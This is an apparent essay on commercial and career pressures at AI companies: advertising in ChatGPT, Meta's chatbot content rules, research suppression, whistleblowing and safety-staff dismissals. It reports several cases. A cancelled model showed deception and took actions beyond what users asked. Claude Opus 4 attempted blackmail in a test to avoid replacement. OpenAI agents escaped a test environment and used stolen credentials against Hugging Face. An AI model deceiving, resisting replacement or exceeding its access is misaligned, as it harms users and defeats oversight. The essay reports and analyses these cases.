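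Zoë Hitzig resigned the same day, after two years as a researcher at OpenAI working on how it built and priced its models and on its safety policies. In an essay for the *New York Times*, she said she didn't object to all advertising and expected the first ads to follow the company's principles. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026) quotes her worry that OpenAI was building "an economic engine that creates strong incentives to override its own rules".

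Hitzig argues that people have confided medical fears, relationship problems and religious beliefs to ChatGPT partly because they thought it had no hidden purpose. In her view, a company that earns money from influencing purchases has a reason to use what it knows about people, and that reason grows stronger as advertising income rises. She compared OpenAI to Facebook, which promised its early users control over their data and later weakened its promises. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer*, she also said that OpenAI was already optimising for engagement.

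OpenAI's principles state that it does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. That can be literally true even though managers set a target for daily users, because a person who visits for two minutes every day counts as much towards the target as one who stays for two hours. The promise also doesn't rule out making people feel they need to come back.

Critics sometimes understate the case for advertising. Every answer a chatbot gives costs money, so a company that loses billions must restrict the free version, raise prices or find someone else to pay. Advertisers can pay for people who can't afford a subscription, and Altman defended the ads on this ground. Hitzig said OpenAI didn't have to choose between running ads and excluding people who can't pay. She proposed using profits from some customers, such as businesses, to pay for others. If that was impossible, she wanted independent oversight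 with real power over the use of data, or a trust or cooperative that would control the data and have a legal duty to users. The first proposal is difficult for a company losing money overall. The other two would allow ads but limit what OpenAI could do with people's conversations, so they address her main worry more directly.

OpenAI's advertising business has grown quickly. Its annualized revenue had reached $1 billion by the end of August, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported in October that more than 100,000 advertisers had used it. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) puts the rate at $3 billion in early December, just after the Cyber Monday sales. OpenAI has projected total revenue of about $35 billion for 2026, so advertising is still a small share.

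At December's rate, advertising brings in $3 billion a year, or $2.50 for each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users. An American Go subscriber pays $96 a year, as much as advertising brings in from about 38 average users. The average is somewhat misleading, because many users see no ads and the December rate may not last. Still, it suggests why managers will want to earn more from each free user, which is the pressure Hitzig expects to weaken the rules.

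After ten months, it is still unclear whether her prediction is right. OpenAI still says it labels ads clearly, keeps them separate from answers and doesn't let them influence what ChatGPT recommends. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes separate systems for choosing ads and writing answers, although the ad system reads the conversation. This separation makes ads less likely to influence answers directly, but it wouldn't stop managers from redesigning the whole chatbot to encourage more shopping.

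Some details have changed in the direction she feared. In February OpenAI promised safeguards against narrow targeting. By August it was offering "custom audiences", and in most campaigns advertisers paid for clicks or optimised for results such as sales. It also planned more natural ways for businesses to interact with users in ChatGPT. None of this clearly breaks the company's principles. OpenAI reported in March that ads had not affected its measures of trust, but outsiders can't check those measures.

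OpenAI decided to introduce ads to raise revenue, as it openly acknowledges, and that revenue also pays for free access. Hitzig's inside knowledge makes her worth listening to, but she was predicting what incentives would do rather than reporting a violation she had seen.

### Meta's rules for chatbots

In August 2025, Reuters reported on an internal Meta document, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", that gave staff and contractors rules for what the company's chatbots could say (Global News, *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*). The rules, more than 200 pages long, permitted chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". They prohibited describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable and, according to *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails*, describing sexual acts to a child during role-play. They also allowed chatbots to give false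 medical information and to write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people.

Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules. Meta deleted the passages about romantic role-play with children after Reuters sent it questions. Andy Stone, a spokesman, said the examples were errors and contradicted company policies, which banned sexualised content about children. He acknowledged that Meta had enforced those policies inconsistently. The company had not revised other passages that Reuters asked about, and it declined to provide the new version of the document.

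In a letter, Senator Markey's office alleged that Meta had changed the rules only because Reuters exposed them, and concluded that the company had no regard for child safety. Meta's own explanation was close to the first claim, although it deleted the rules shortly before Reuters published its report. The document can't establish whether Meta disregarded child safety, because that is a judgement about motives. Meta later added further rules for teenagers' conversations with its chatbots.

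This seems unlikely to have been only a slip, because staff had written out examples and several departments had approved them. People who approve a 200-page document may not read every example closely, though. Meta earns most of its money from advertising in apps where people spend a lot of time, so it had a commercial reason to make its chatbots engaging. But Reuters' report doesn't show that anyone wrote these rules to increase usage.

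Deleting the passages cost Meta almost nothing, unless what they allowed was attracting a lot of use. A company that thought carefully about its own interests would probably have removed them long before a reporter asked, because they would look so damaging. The most plausible explanation is that Meta's approval process didn't lead anyone to stop the rules while they were private. Why the staff wrote them remains uncertain.

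### A launch that OpenAI cancelled

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch the following month. Researchers had raised safety concerns during internal tests, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited by Reuters in CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Saachi Jain, who leads OpenAI's safety systems, explained the decision in a statement. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model showed what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what people had asked for without checking with them.

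The cancellation hurt OpenAI commercially. The company had missed sales targets earlier in the year while Anthropic gained customers in coding and business, and the cancelled model was meant for both ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. In November, OpenAI said its stricter safety requirements were slowing its releases. But it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, that same month, so the cancellation may have cost it only weeks of sales.

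The decision also suggests that OpenAI learned something from the GPT-4o episode. In May 2025, OpenAI admitted that it had used tests for deception mostly to track progress rather than to block launches. It promised to treat deception and other problems with a model's behaviour as reasons to stop a release, even when users liked the model. Sixteen months later, it stopped a release because of deception. In December 2025, however, executives had overruled employees who wanted to delay GPT-5.2 to improve it, according to the *Journal*.

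There was also a commercial reason for the cancellation, because a deceptive model is a bad product. If a business pays an AI agent to repair some software, and the agent reports success without fixing the fault or deletes files that nobody asked it to touch, the business suffers the harm, often notices it quickly and can switch to a rival. Reputation mattered too, since the decision came in the same month as Coxon's public resignation from Anthropic, when concern about the labs was unusually high.

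A sycophantic chatbot may harm people who enjoy talking to it, come back every day and give it a thumbs-up. The same desire for income can therefore lead a company to release a flattering model and hold back a deceptive one, even if its managers care equally about both dangers. OpenAI's stated safety concerns are enough to explain why it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, but its commercial interest may also have been enough, and nobody outside the company can tell how much each mattered. The cancellation would be much stronger evidence of restraint if customers had liked the model and the danger had fallen mainly on other people.

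## Do companies hold back research that could embarrass them?

Outsiders know that GPT-6.1 Astra was deceptive because OpenAI tested it and then confirmed the problem. OpenAI never released the model, so few people outside the company could have found out. Even after a model is released, its developer can see much more than anyone else. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) lists several things that only AI companies have, including logs of users' conversations, safety incident reports and internal test results.

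OpenAI used its own data to estimate that about one in 1,400 ChatGPT users shows possible signs of psychosis or mania. An outside researcher who surveyed 1,000 users would most likely find one such person or none. If a company doesn't publish a finding like this, nobody else is in a good position to discover it.

### From a finding to a published paper

Suppose a researcher at an AI company finds that its chatbot suggests lower-paid careers to women than to men with the same qualifications. She will usually need permission to publish this. Her manager checks whether the work is sound. Lawyers look for anything that might breach privacy law, reveal a trade secret or help somebody sue. Communications staff consider how journalists would describe the result, and policy staff consider what legislators would do with it. Any of these people may ask for changes or a delay.

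Companies can have good reasons to hold back research. Conversation logs can identify people even without their names, a paper on defeating a model's safeguards can help criminals, and rivals can copy a training method. The draft may also be wrong. But these reasons rarely justify publishing nothing. A company can protect privacy by publishing percentages instead of conversations, so it would need some other reason to withhold the percentages too. Engineers can fix a security flaw before the researcher describes it.

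Mild caution at each step of review can add up to a large distortion. Suppose that four reviewers in turn each approve 95% of the flattering papers that they see and 80% of the unflattering ones. About 81% of the flattering papers would pass all four reviews, but only 41% of the unflattering ones would. If researchers wrote equal numbers of each, two-thirds of the published papers would be flattering, even if every paper was accurate. Researchers who expect a refusal may also choose a safer subject, which leaves no rejected paper to leak.

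### Google's sensitive topics

In 2020 Google added a stricter review for what it called sensitive topics. That December, Reuters reported, based on internal messages and interviews with researchers, that staff had to consult legal, policy and public relations teams before working on subjects such as analysing faces or sorting people by race, gender or political views. In at least three cases, Google had asked researchers not to cast its technology in a negative light. A senior manager told researchers writing a paper on recommendation systems, which pick what people see on sites like YouTube, to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that they shouldn't hide from the real challenges. Their draft had mentioned concerns that such systems can spread disinformation and polarise people politically. The published version said instead that the systems can promote accurate information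 and fairness.

Timnit Gebru, one of the two researchers behind *Gender Shades*, was co-leading Google's ethical AI team when she helped write a paper on the risks of large language models, including their energy use and the biases they absorb from text on the internet. Google told her to withdraw the paper or remove Google employees' names from it. She asked who had objected and why, and said she would agree on a date to leave if Google did not meet her conditions. Google replied that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately. Gebru says the company fired her.

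Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI research, said the authors had submitted the paper for review only a day before their deadline. He also said it ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased, and so fell below Google's standard. Another Google researcher, Nicolas Le Roux, wrote that reviewers had always checked his papers for confidential material and never for the quality of the literature review. Authors can normally fix an omission like the one Dean described by adding a few references, though he may have been right that the work was missing. A conference published the paper in March 2021, and the dispute had made it far better known.

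In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its publication rules, with a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI (Nolan, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, 2026). The newspaper had spoken to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to research elsewhere.

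Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that, according to some researchers, DeepMind had held back work in which Google's models did worse than others. An embargo on a new training method is an ordinary way to protect a trade secret, but it is hard to see what secret a poor score for a public model would reveal. The researchers said the lab had also held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, so embarrassment can't be the only explanation. Perhaps managers wanted to avoid a public quarrel with a rival.

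Secrecy can make it harder to recruit people who want to publish. Nolan cites figures from Zeki Data, which tracks technical staff. DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and engineers for every one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about 2 in the third quarter of 2026. Zeki's researchers think the publication rules may have made the lab less attractive. That is plausible, but current and former staff also mentioned rivals' money, and the lab has shifted from open-ended science towards products.

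### OpenAI's economists

In late 2024, OpenAI moved its economists to work under its new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji. Fortune (2024) reported that the company was disbanding their old team, which had studied how ready OpenAI and the world were for very powerful AI. Chatterji reportedly answers to Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's relations with governments, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI accused of self-censoring research that paints AI in a bad light*. Lehane's job gives him a reason to care how legislators will react to a study, whatever its quality.

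In December 2025 *WIRED* reported, citing four anonymous sources, that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing evidence that AI could harm the economy. Futurism's *Closed Book* recounts that at least two members of the economics team had left in frustration. One of them, Tom Cunningham, had resigned that September. According to the sources, he wrote in a farewell message that the team was torn between doing rigorous research and serving as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm".

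eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* describes the company's defence. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, answered Cunningham in an internal message that *WIRED* saw. Kwon argued that OpenAI should not avoid hard subjects, but that a company putting AI into the world must also build solutions to the problems it raises. OpenAI said in a statement that its economists did rigorous work on both the benefits of AI and the disruption it may cause.

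Cunningham knew the team well, and he was writing to colleagues who could have contradicted him. But he described a general pressure, which is weaker evidence than an example of a finished study that somebody refused to release.

A more specific allegation appeared in April 2026 in a *New York Times* article by Jasmine Sun. Several people, again anonymous, told Sun that Lehane had stopped or sidelined research on AI's effects on the environment, the gap between men's and women's use of ChatGPT, the gap between cities and the countryside, how ChatGPT steers people's career choices, and long-run economic forecasts. Other writers have repeated the allegation, but it goes back to Sun's article, which Saunders examines in detail in *AI Politics 13*.

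Lehane spoke to Sun on the record and, by Saunders' account, did not deny that OpenAI was deprioritizing some kinds of research. "We want to do applied physics, not theoretical physics," he said. "Theoretical" is a fair description of long-run forecasting, since nobody has much data on what a technology a few years old will do to the economy over decades. It fits the other four subjects poorly, since counting ChatGPT's rural users, for example, is clearly applied research.

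Sun's sources also described a rule that OpenAI would not release anything about a problem until it had a solution. Security researchers similarly keep a flaw secret until engineers have repaired it, because criminals could exploit it. But nobody can exploit the news that women use ChatGPT less than men. Schools, governments or other companies may also be better able than OpenAI to solve such a problem, and they can't start until they know about it.

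OpenAI has published on some of these subjects. In September 2025, it presented a large study of how people use ChatGPT, which found that the gender gap among users was shrinking. The company was therefore willing to discuss that gap, at least when the findings were favorable. Nobody outside the company knows what the project that Lehane allegedly stopped would have found, or how far it had got.

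OpenAI's economists have also written about job losses. In 2026 they estimated that 18% of American jobs are at relatively high risk in the near term, according to Morningstar's *Even OpenAI's top economist thinks the AI job apocalypse is overstated*. About 160 million Americans work, so that would be nearly 30 million jobs. The economists presented the figure as reassuring, because most jobs fell outside the group and those inside it were more likely to change or grow than to disappear. The study is evidence that OpenAI will publish some research about disruption, but it is also consistent with Cunningham's complaint about advocacy.

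In June 2026, OpenAI announced a programme to support outside economists who study the effects of AI (OpenAI, 2026). This could make it harder to suppress embarrassing findings, since their careers don't depend on OpenAI. However, the company approves how applicants use its data and may favour proposals that match its own research priorities, so an outsider is unlikely to get the data for a study that OpenAI doesn't want done.

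### Meta's research on young users

Lawsuits have forced Meta to hand over internal documents, so there is much better evidence about its research than about OpenAI's. Most of this evidence concerns Facebook and Instagram, whose software chooses what people see, rather than chatbots. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked internal studies, including some on Instagram's effects on teenage girls. Meta then sharply reduced its internal research and data sharing, according to Platformer.

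In 2020, before the leak, Meta worked with the survey firm Nielsen on "Project Mercury", a study of what happened when people stopped using Facebook. After a week, they reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and comparison of themselves with others. Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) reports that school districts suing Meta allege the company shut the research down because of this result. According to The National's *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege* (2025), a Meta spokesman told reporters that the company had stopped the study because its method was flawed.

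The method may well have been flawed, because people know when they have given up Facebook, and those who expect to feel better may say they do. But Meta could have published the result with that warning or designed a better experiment.

The plaintiffs also accuse Meta of publishing only part of a result. Their lawyers say in a brief, reported in The Markup's *We're basically pushers* (2026), that Meta's researchers found "mild" problematic use of Facebook among 55% of users and "severe" problems among 3.1%. They say the company published only the smaller figure and called it an upper bound on problematic use. A definition that covers more than half of all users may be too broad to be useful, so Meta could reasonably have emphasised the severe cases. But if the brief describes the research correctly, calling 3.1% an upper bound is much harder to defend.

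In September 2025, six current and former Meta researchers alleged that after Haugen's leak the company's lawyers had screened, edited and sometimes vetoed research on children's safety in virtual reality (summarised in PhilSTAR Life's *Former Meta researchers testify company buried child safety studies*, 2025). One of them, Jason Sattizahn, told senators that Meta had erased data. Meta's spokeswoman, Dani Lever, said the allegations rested on a few examples "stitched together to fit a predetermined and false narrative", and that Meta had no blanket ban on research about children under 13. Another of the researchers, Cayce Savage, told the senators that this reply was untruthful (*Questions for the Record for Cayce Savage*, 2025).

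Four internal Meta documents give some support to the claim about lawyers. The D.C. Superior Court's *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege* describes messages from 2022 and 2023 in which Meta researchers passed on legal advice. In two of the documents, the lawyers wanted researchers to remove passages showing that Meta knew teenagers were developmentally vulnerable, because government investigators could use them. The third concerned efforts to block or redesign research on teenagers' mental health, and the fourth concerned a presentation to executives about harmful content that teenagers had seen. Judge Yvonne Williams noted that the advice included the words "remove", "block" and "limit", and that Meta did not challenge the accuracy of the messages.

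A company can normally keep its lawyers' advice secret, but not if it sought the advice to commit a crime, fraud or similar misconduct. In October 2025 Williams ruled that this exception applied and ordered Meta to hand over the documents. She found only probable cause, and said she was not deciding whether Meta had done anything wrong. In January 2026 a federal judge in California decided that the exception did not apply to certain Meta documents about its research on young users, apparently the same four (Field, 2026, *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row*). The District of Columbia's appeals court let Williams' order stand in July because it found no "clear and indisputable error", which is a much weaker endorsement than agreeing with her.

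Meta replied that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*. This could be true even if the lawyers gave all the advice in the messages, because a researcher who leaves a passage out of a report, or never runs a study, has not destroyed any findings.

In August 2026 Meta settled claims by 47 states for about $17 billion, according to PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). The states had built much of their case on Meta's own research, which gives other companies one more reason not to do such research. An independent auditor will now check whether Meta keeps its promises, but can see only material that is not legally privileged, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). The auditor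 therefore might not see legal advice of the kind in the four documents.

### What companies publish

All these cases became public because somebody complained or sued, so they can't show how common the practice is. Strauss and colleagues instead counted what companies do publish. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. Of these, 1,178 were about safety or reliability. After dividing the credit for joint papers, they found that safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities', so on this measure companies give safety somewhat more attention than academics do.

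The companies published less about what happens once people are using a product. Only 4% of their papers covered areas that Strauss and colleagues consider high-risk, such as medicine and misinformation, compared with 6% of university papers. The table shows five of these areas, with rates calculated from the study's totals of 1,527 company papers and 3,578 university papers.

| Subject | Company papers | University papers | Company papers per 1,000 | University papers per 1,000 |
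|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (invented facts, coding errors) | 24 | 28 | 15.7 | 7.8 |
| Medical uses | 9 | 53 | 5.9 | 14.8 |
| Misinformation | 8 | 53 | 5.2 | 14.8 |
| Finance | 9 | 36 | 5.9 | 10.1 |
| Behaviour (sycophancy, persuasion, addiction) | 6 | 16 | 3.9 | 4.5 |

Relative to their output, companies wrote about a third as much as universities on misinformation but twice as much on accuracy. A chatbot that invents facts is embarrassing, but paying customers have already noticed the problem and want it fixed, while misinformation mostly harms people other than the customer.

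Companies and universities hardly differed in their attention to behaviour, and Strauss and colleagues found no papers on addiction or on people forming relationships with chatbots. That count apparently leaves out OpenAI and MIT's March 2025 study of heavy ChatGPT users. The researchers searched for keywords in titles and abstracts, so they may have missed other relevant work. Companies may also write little about medicine because universities have hospitals. Above all, a count of published papers can't show how many others a company started and stopped, so it is evidence of what companies choose to study and release, not specifically of suppression.

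Other evidence suggests that companies publish less than they used to. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) covers five AI conferences from 2014 to 2024. The share of experimental papers with an author from industry peaked between 2018 and 2021 and has since fallen. Since 2018, however, these papers have documented their methods better than purely academic ones. Growing secrecy could explain the fall in industry's share, but so could companies moving researchers into product teams.

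### Which embarrassing findings come out

Strauss and colleagues also left out system cards, the safety reports that companies issue with new models. System cards contain some of the most unflattering things AI companies have published about their own products. In May 2025, Anthropic reported in the system card for Claude Opus 4 that the model tried to blackmail a fictional engineer in 84% of runs of one test to avoid being replaced. A month earlier, OpenAI reported that its o3 model gave false answers to 33% of a set of questions about people, about twice the rate of an older model. Both results led to bad headlines, which the companies must have expected.

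These failures resemble what Widder and colleagues call bugs. Nobody at Anthropic wanted a model that blackmails people, so the company could publish the result and promise to work on the problem. Such a result may even help a lab a little, because it suggests that the model is capable and the testers are thorough.

The research that companies have allegedly stopped or restricted is mostly about the product or the business as a whole. If teenagers feel better when they stop using a social network, its engineers may have no way to fix the problem while keeping them on it. Improving an AI model won't necessarily reduce job losses, and may well increase them. Legislators also have more reason to restrict a business over findings like these than over a failed test, which mainly shows engineers what to fix.

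Anthropic, however, has published unflattering research on how its products affect customers. In one experiment that Saunders describes, junior engineers using its coding tool finished not much faster than others and understood their work less well. Another Anthropic study described users who let its chatbot make personal decisions for them and later regretted it. Neither problem has an obvious fix. Saunders suggests that Anthropic's brand depends partly on publishing bad results, so candour may benefit Anthropic when it would not benefit a company with a different reputation.

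OpenAI's study with MIT is another exception. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it began after people testing a more humanlike voice for ChatGPT told the chatbot "I'll miss you". OpenAI had never studied users' emotional attachment before, and it published the results even though the heaviest users had done worst. By contrast, DeepMind allegedly held back poor scores that were much closer to bugs.

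The contrast may also look sharper than it is, because employees are more likely to tell reporters about a withheld study of children or jobs than about a failed technical test, and newspapers are more likely to print that story. Companies could be leaving many failed technical tests out of their system cards without outsiders knowing.

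## What does speaking up cost an employee?

Whether employees reveal an unflattering finding that their company has kept to itself depends partly on what they would lose. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people who think an organisation is getting worse can leave (exit) or complain and try to change it (voice). Loyalty makes them slower to leave and more willing to complain first. Voice also works better when managers believe that the person complaining might leave.

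An AI researcher with a concern can raise it inside the company, speak publicly while she still works there, or report it to a regulator or another authority. She can also leave, either quietly or while explaining her reasons in public. The table shows the usual downsides of each choice for someone working in the United States. Unvested shares are shares the company has promised an employee but that she has not yet worked long enough to own.

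| Choice | Pay and unvested shares | Work visa | References | Access to models and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise it inside | Usually safe, but promotion may suffer | Usually safe | Depend on her manager | Kept, unless managers reassign her |
| Speak publicly while employed | Lost if the company fires her | At risk along with the job | Worse at some firms, better at others | May shrink if colleagues become wary |
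| Report to an authority | Lost if the company finds out and fires her, though she may be able to sue | At risk along with the job | Unharmed while the report is confidential | Kept while the report is confidential |
| Resign quietly | Both stop | Needs a new sponsor | Usually good | Lost |
| Resign and say why | Both stop | Needs a new sponsor | Worse at some firms, better at others | Lost, and former colleagues may stop talking to her |

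Most OpenAI staff work at will, as Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* points out. The company can dismiss them without giving a reason, so even an internal complaint carries some risk. The risk is greater for people on H-1B visas, who normally have at most 60 days to find a new employer after losing a job.

The law does not always protect employees who report to an authority, though this may look like the safest way to go outside the company. According to LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, California's most important whistleblower law covers reports of lawbreaking but not reports of serious dangers that are legal. Many of the things that worry safety researchers are legal, so that law would not cover reports about them.

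### How shares tie staff to a company

Suppose a researcher joins a lab and receives shares worth $2 million, a quarter of which become hers each year. After a year, the lab's value has quadrupled and the shares are worth $8 million. She owns $2 million of them and would lose the other $6 million by leaving. If the lab's value had not changed, she would lose only $1.5 million. Leaving therefore costs an employee most when the lab's value has risen fast, which may also be when its models are improving fastest and she has most reason to worry.

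Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that Anthropic's stock market listing might value it at nearly $2 trillion and that OpenAI was aiming for more than $1 trillion. A listing makes it easier for staff to sell the shares they already own, usually after a wait of some months. Someone who has sold enough can afford to speak up or leave, but a listing doesn't release shares that have yet to vest.

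Shares also influence where people go when they leave. A rival lab can replace the shares a researcher gives up, but a charity, university or regulator usually can't. She may therefore lose much less money by joining a rival than by joining an organisation that tries to monitor AI companies.

A public warning would rarely cost an employee much by lowering the share price. If it cut the value of a $1 trillion lab by 0.1%, an employee with $8 million in shares would lose $8,000. But if her colleagues together held a tenth of the company, they would lose $100 million. She probably has more reason to fear their resentment, or dismissal, than her own loss on the shares. The same shares can encourage her to raise a danger inside the company if it might cause an expensive scandal, since her colleagues would lose money from that too.

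A large financial stake may affect what people believe. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, said in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) that the majority's opinions and people's incentives shape which views count as reasonable at a company. He was not surprised that labs had concluded that winning the race themselves would be good for humanity. The effect of money is hard to isolate, because people who already held that view were also more likely to take the job.

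### The exit agreements at OpenAI

An employee who leaves a company normally loses only unvested shares. Until May 2024, OpenAI also threatened to take vested equity, which is pay already earned, from departing staff who refused to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement. A confidentiality clause barred those who signed from revealing the agreement.

Kokotajlo refused to sign. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the equity he risked at nearly $2 million. He estimated that it was 85% of his family's net worth, so losing it would have left them with about $350,000.

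Because the agreements were secret, outsiders could not tell whether a former employee who never criticised OpenAI had no complaints or had signed one. Quiet departures from the company before May 2024 are therefore poor evidence that people left happy.

That month, the news site Vox revealed the agreements. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's research on controlling AI much more capable than people, had resigned the same week, and Leike had written that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman responded to Vox's report by saying that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the clause should not have existed. That may be true, but the clause could still have kept people quiet, since a company seldom needs to carry out a threat that nearly everyone obeys. Within about a week, OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel their equity, and it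 released most of them from the promise not to criticise it.

Sayidali and colleagues say that OpenAI backed down because of the media coverage. OpenAI also gave up little, since a former employee's silence no longer made the company look good once everybody knew the silence might have been bought.

Disputes over other restrictions lasted longer. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for a "right to warn" the public about advanced AI. According to Sayidali and colleagues, they objected that sweeping confidentiality terms kept them from speaking about the dangers they saw. The signatories who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously. In July, according to Transformer, insiders said that OpenAI's agreements seemed to require staff to ask permission before taking concerns to regulators. OpenAI denied ever trying to prevent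 such reports, and published its whistleblowing policy that October.

### Public dissent in 2026

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building better ones. By September, Nolan put the number of signers at more than 1,300, a hundred times as many as had signed a letter in 2024. They included senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. The labs had grown a great deal in those two years, and the new letter was also safer to sign, because the signers were asking for help with a problem that the companies share and no lab could easily punish so many people at once.

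Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in early September was more confrontational. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces his resignation post, in which he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought Anthropic's staff understood the danger but believed they had to get there first because nobody else would be careful. He also said that executives and senior researchers chose their words to sound sensible in the press, while admitting in private that they were afraid.

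Other researchers had resigned with public warnings, including Zoë Hitzig, who left OpenAI over its advertising. This time, unusually, two people still working at Anthropic publicly backed some of Coxon's claims. Evan Hubinger's reply to Coxon included his estimate of the chance that AI kills everyone. Samuel Marks, who leads the company's cognitive oversight team, said he was speaking only for himself and wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He thought companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. A few days later, Benton (2026) wrote in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that Hubinger, his former manager, meant what he said, and that many of his former colleagues were terrified.

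On 1 October, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. In a statement to CBS News (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026), the company said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".

Korbak and Balesni had been investigating an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July. A group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to audit the incident independently. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak was METR's technical point of contact.

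The three researchers replied on 8 October with a four-page letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and two other advisory bodies, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). *The Information* had published an article in September about concerns over how well OpenAI could monitor its Astra model, and the researchers denied leaking those concerns to it. They also denied any wrongdoing in their dealings with METR, and worried that OpenAI might use their dismissal to justify giving outside auditors less access.

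Korbak, Wang and Balesni also gave separate accounts of their firings. Korbak said OpenAI told him, but never put in writing, that it had fired him over how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said OpenAI's reason for firing her was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting, and its IT staff had not acted on her request to remove it. Balesni had been working on OpenAI's commitments to keep its models monitorable, and the letter says he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. He believed the company had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

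OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not disclose the specific reasons or link the decision to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

Outsiders can't tell who is right. A company must be able to dismiss people who misuse confidential information, and it may have legal reasons not to publish details about former employees. But Korbak's job required him to give information to outsiders, so the question is whether he went beyond his instructions. METR knows what he told it, and OpenAI's safety committees could compare that with what managers asked him to do. Even if OpenAI was right, colleagues who haven't seen the evidence may decide to tell auditors as little as possible.

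OpenAI had faced a similar accusation in January, when it fired a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about children's safety. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee and that her objections played no part. She denies the discrimination. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody can prove such a dismissal was retaliation. An employer with a legitimate reason would also find it hard to convince the rest of the staff that the dismissal was fair.

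David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI around the time of the October dismissals, had overseen safety reports for 12 frontier model launches, according to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). In an essay in *The Atlantic* on 3 October, he objected to what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which it releases a system, looks for problems and then strengthens the safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his argument that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", which grow as the systems become more capable. He wanted labs to plan as carefully as nuclear power plants and busy airports do. He wrote that in three and a half years at OpenAI, he had never met a colleague with experience of keeping aeroplanes or reactors safe.

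OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. It had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra a few days earlier, which supports this. But holding back a release would not have protected Hugging Face, because the agents that broke in were still being tested. OpenAI also promised to strengthen security in its research and testing environments. This answers Robinson's criticism more directly, but the promise came after the failure, and fixing problems after they happen is the method he was criticising.

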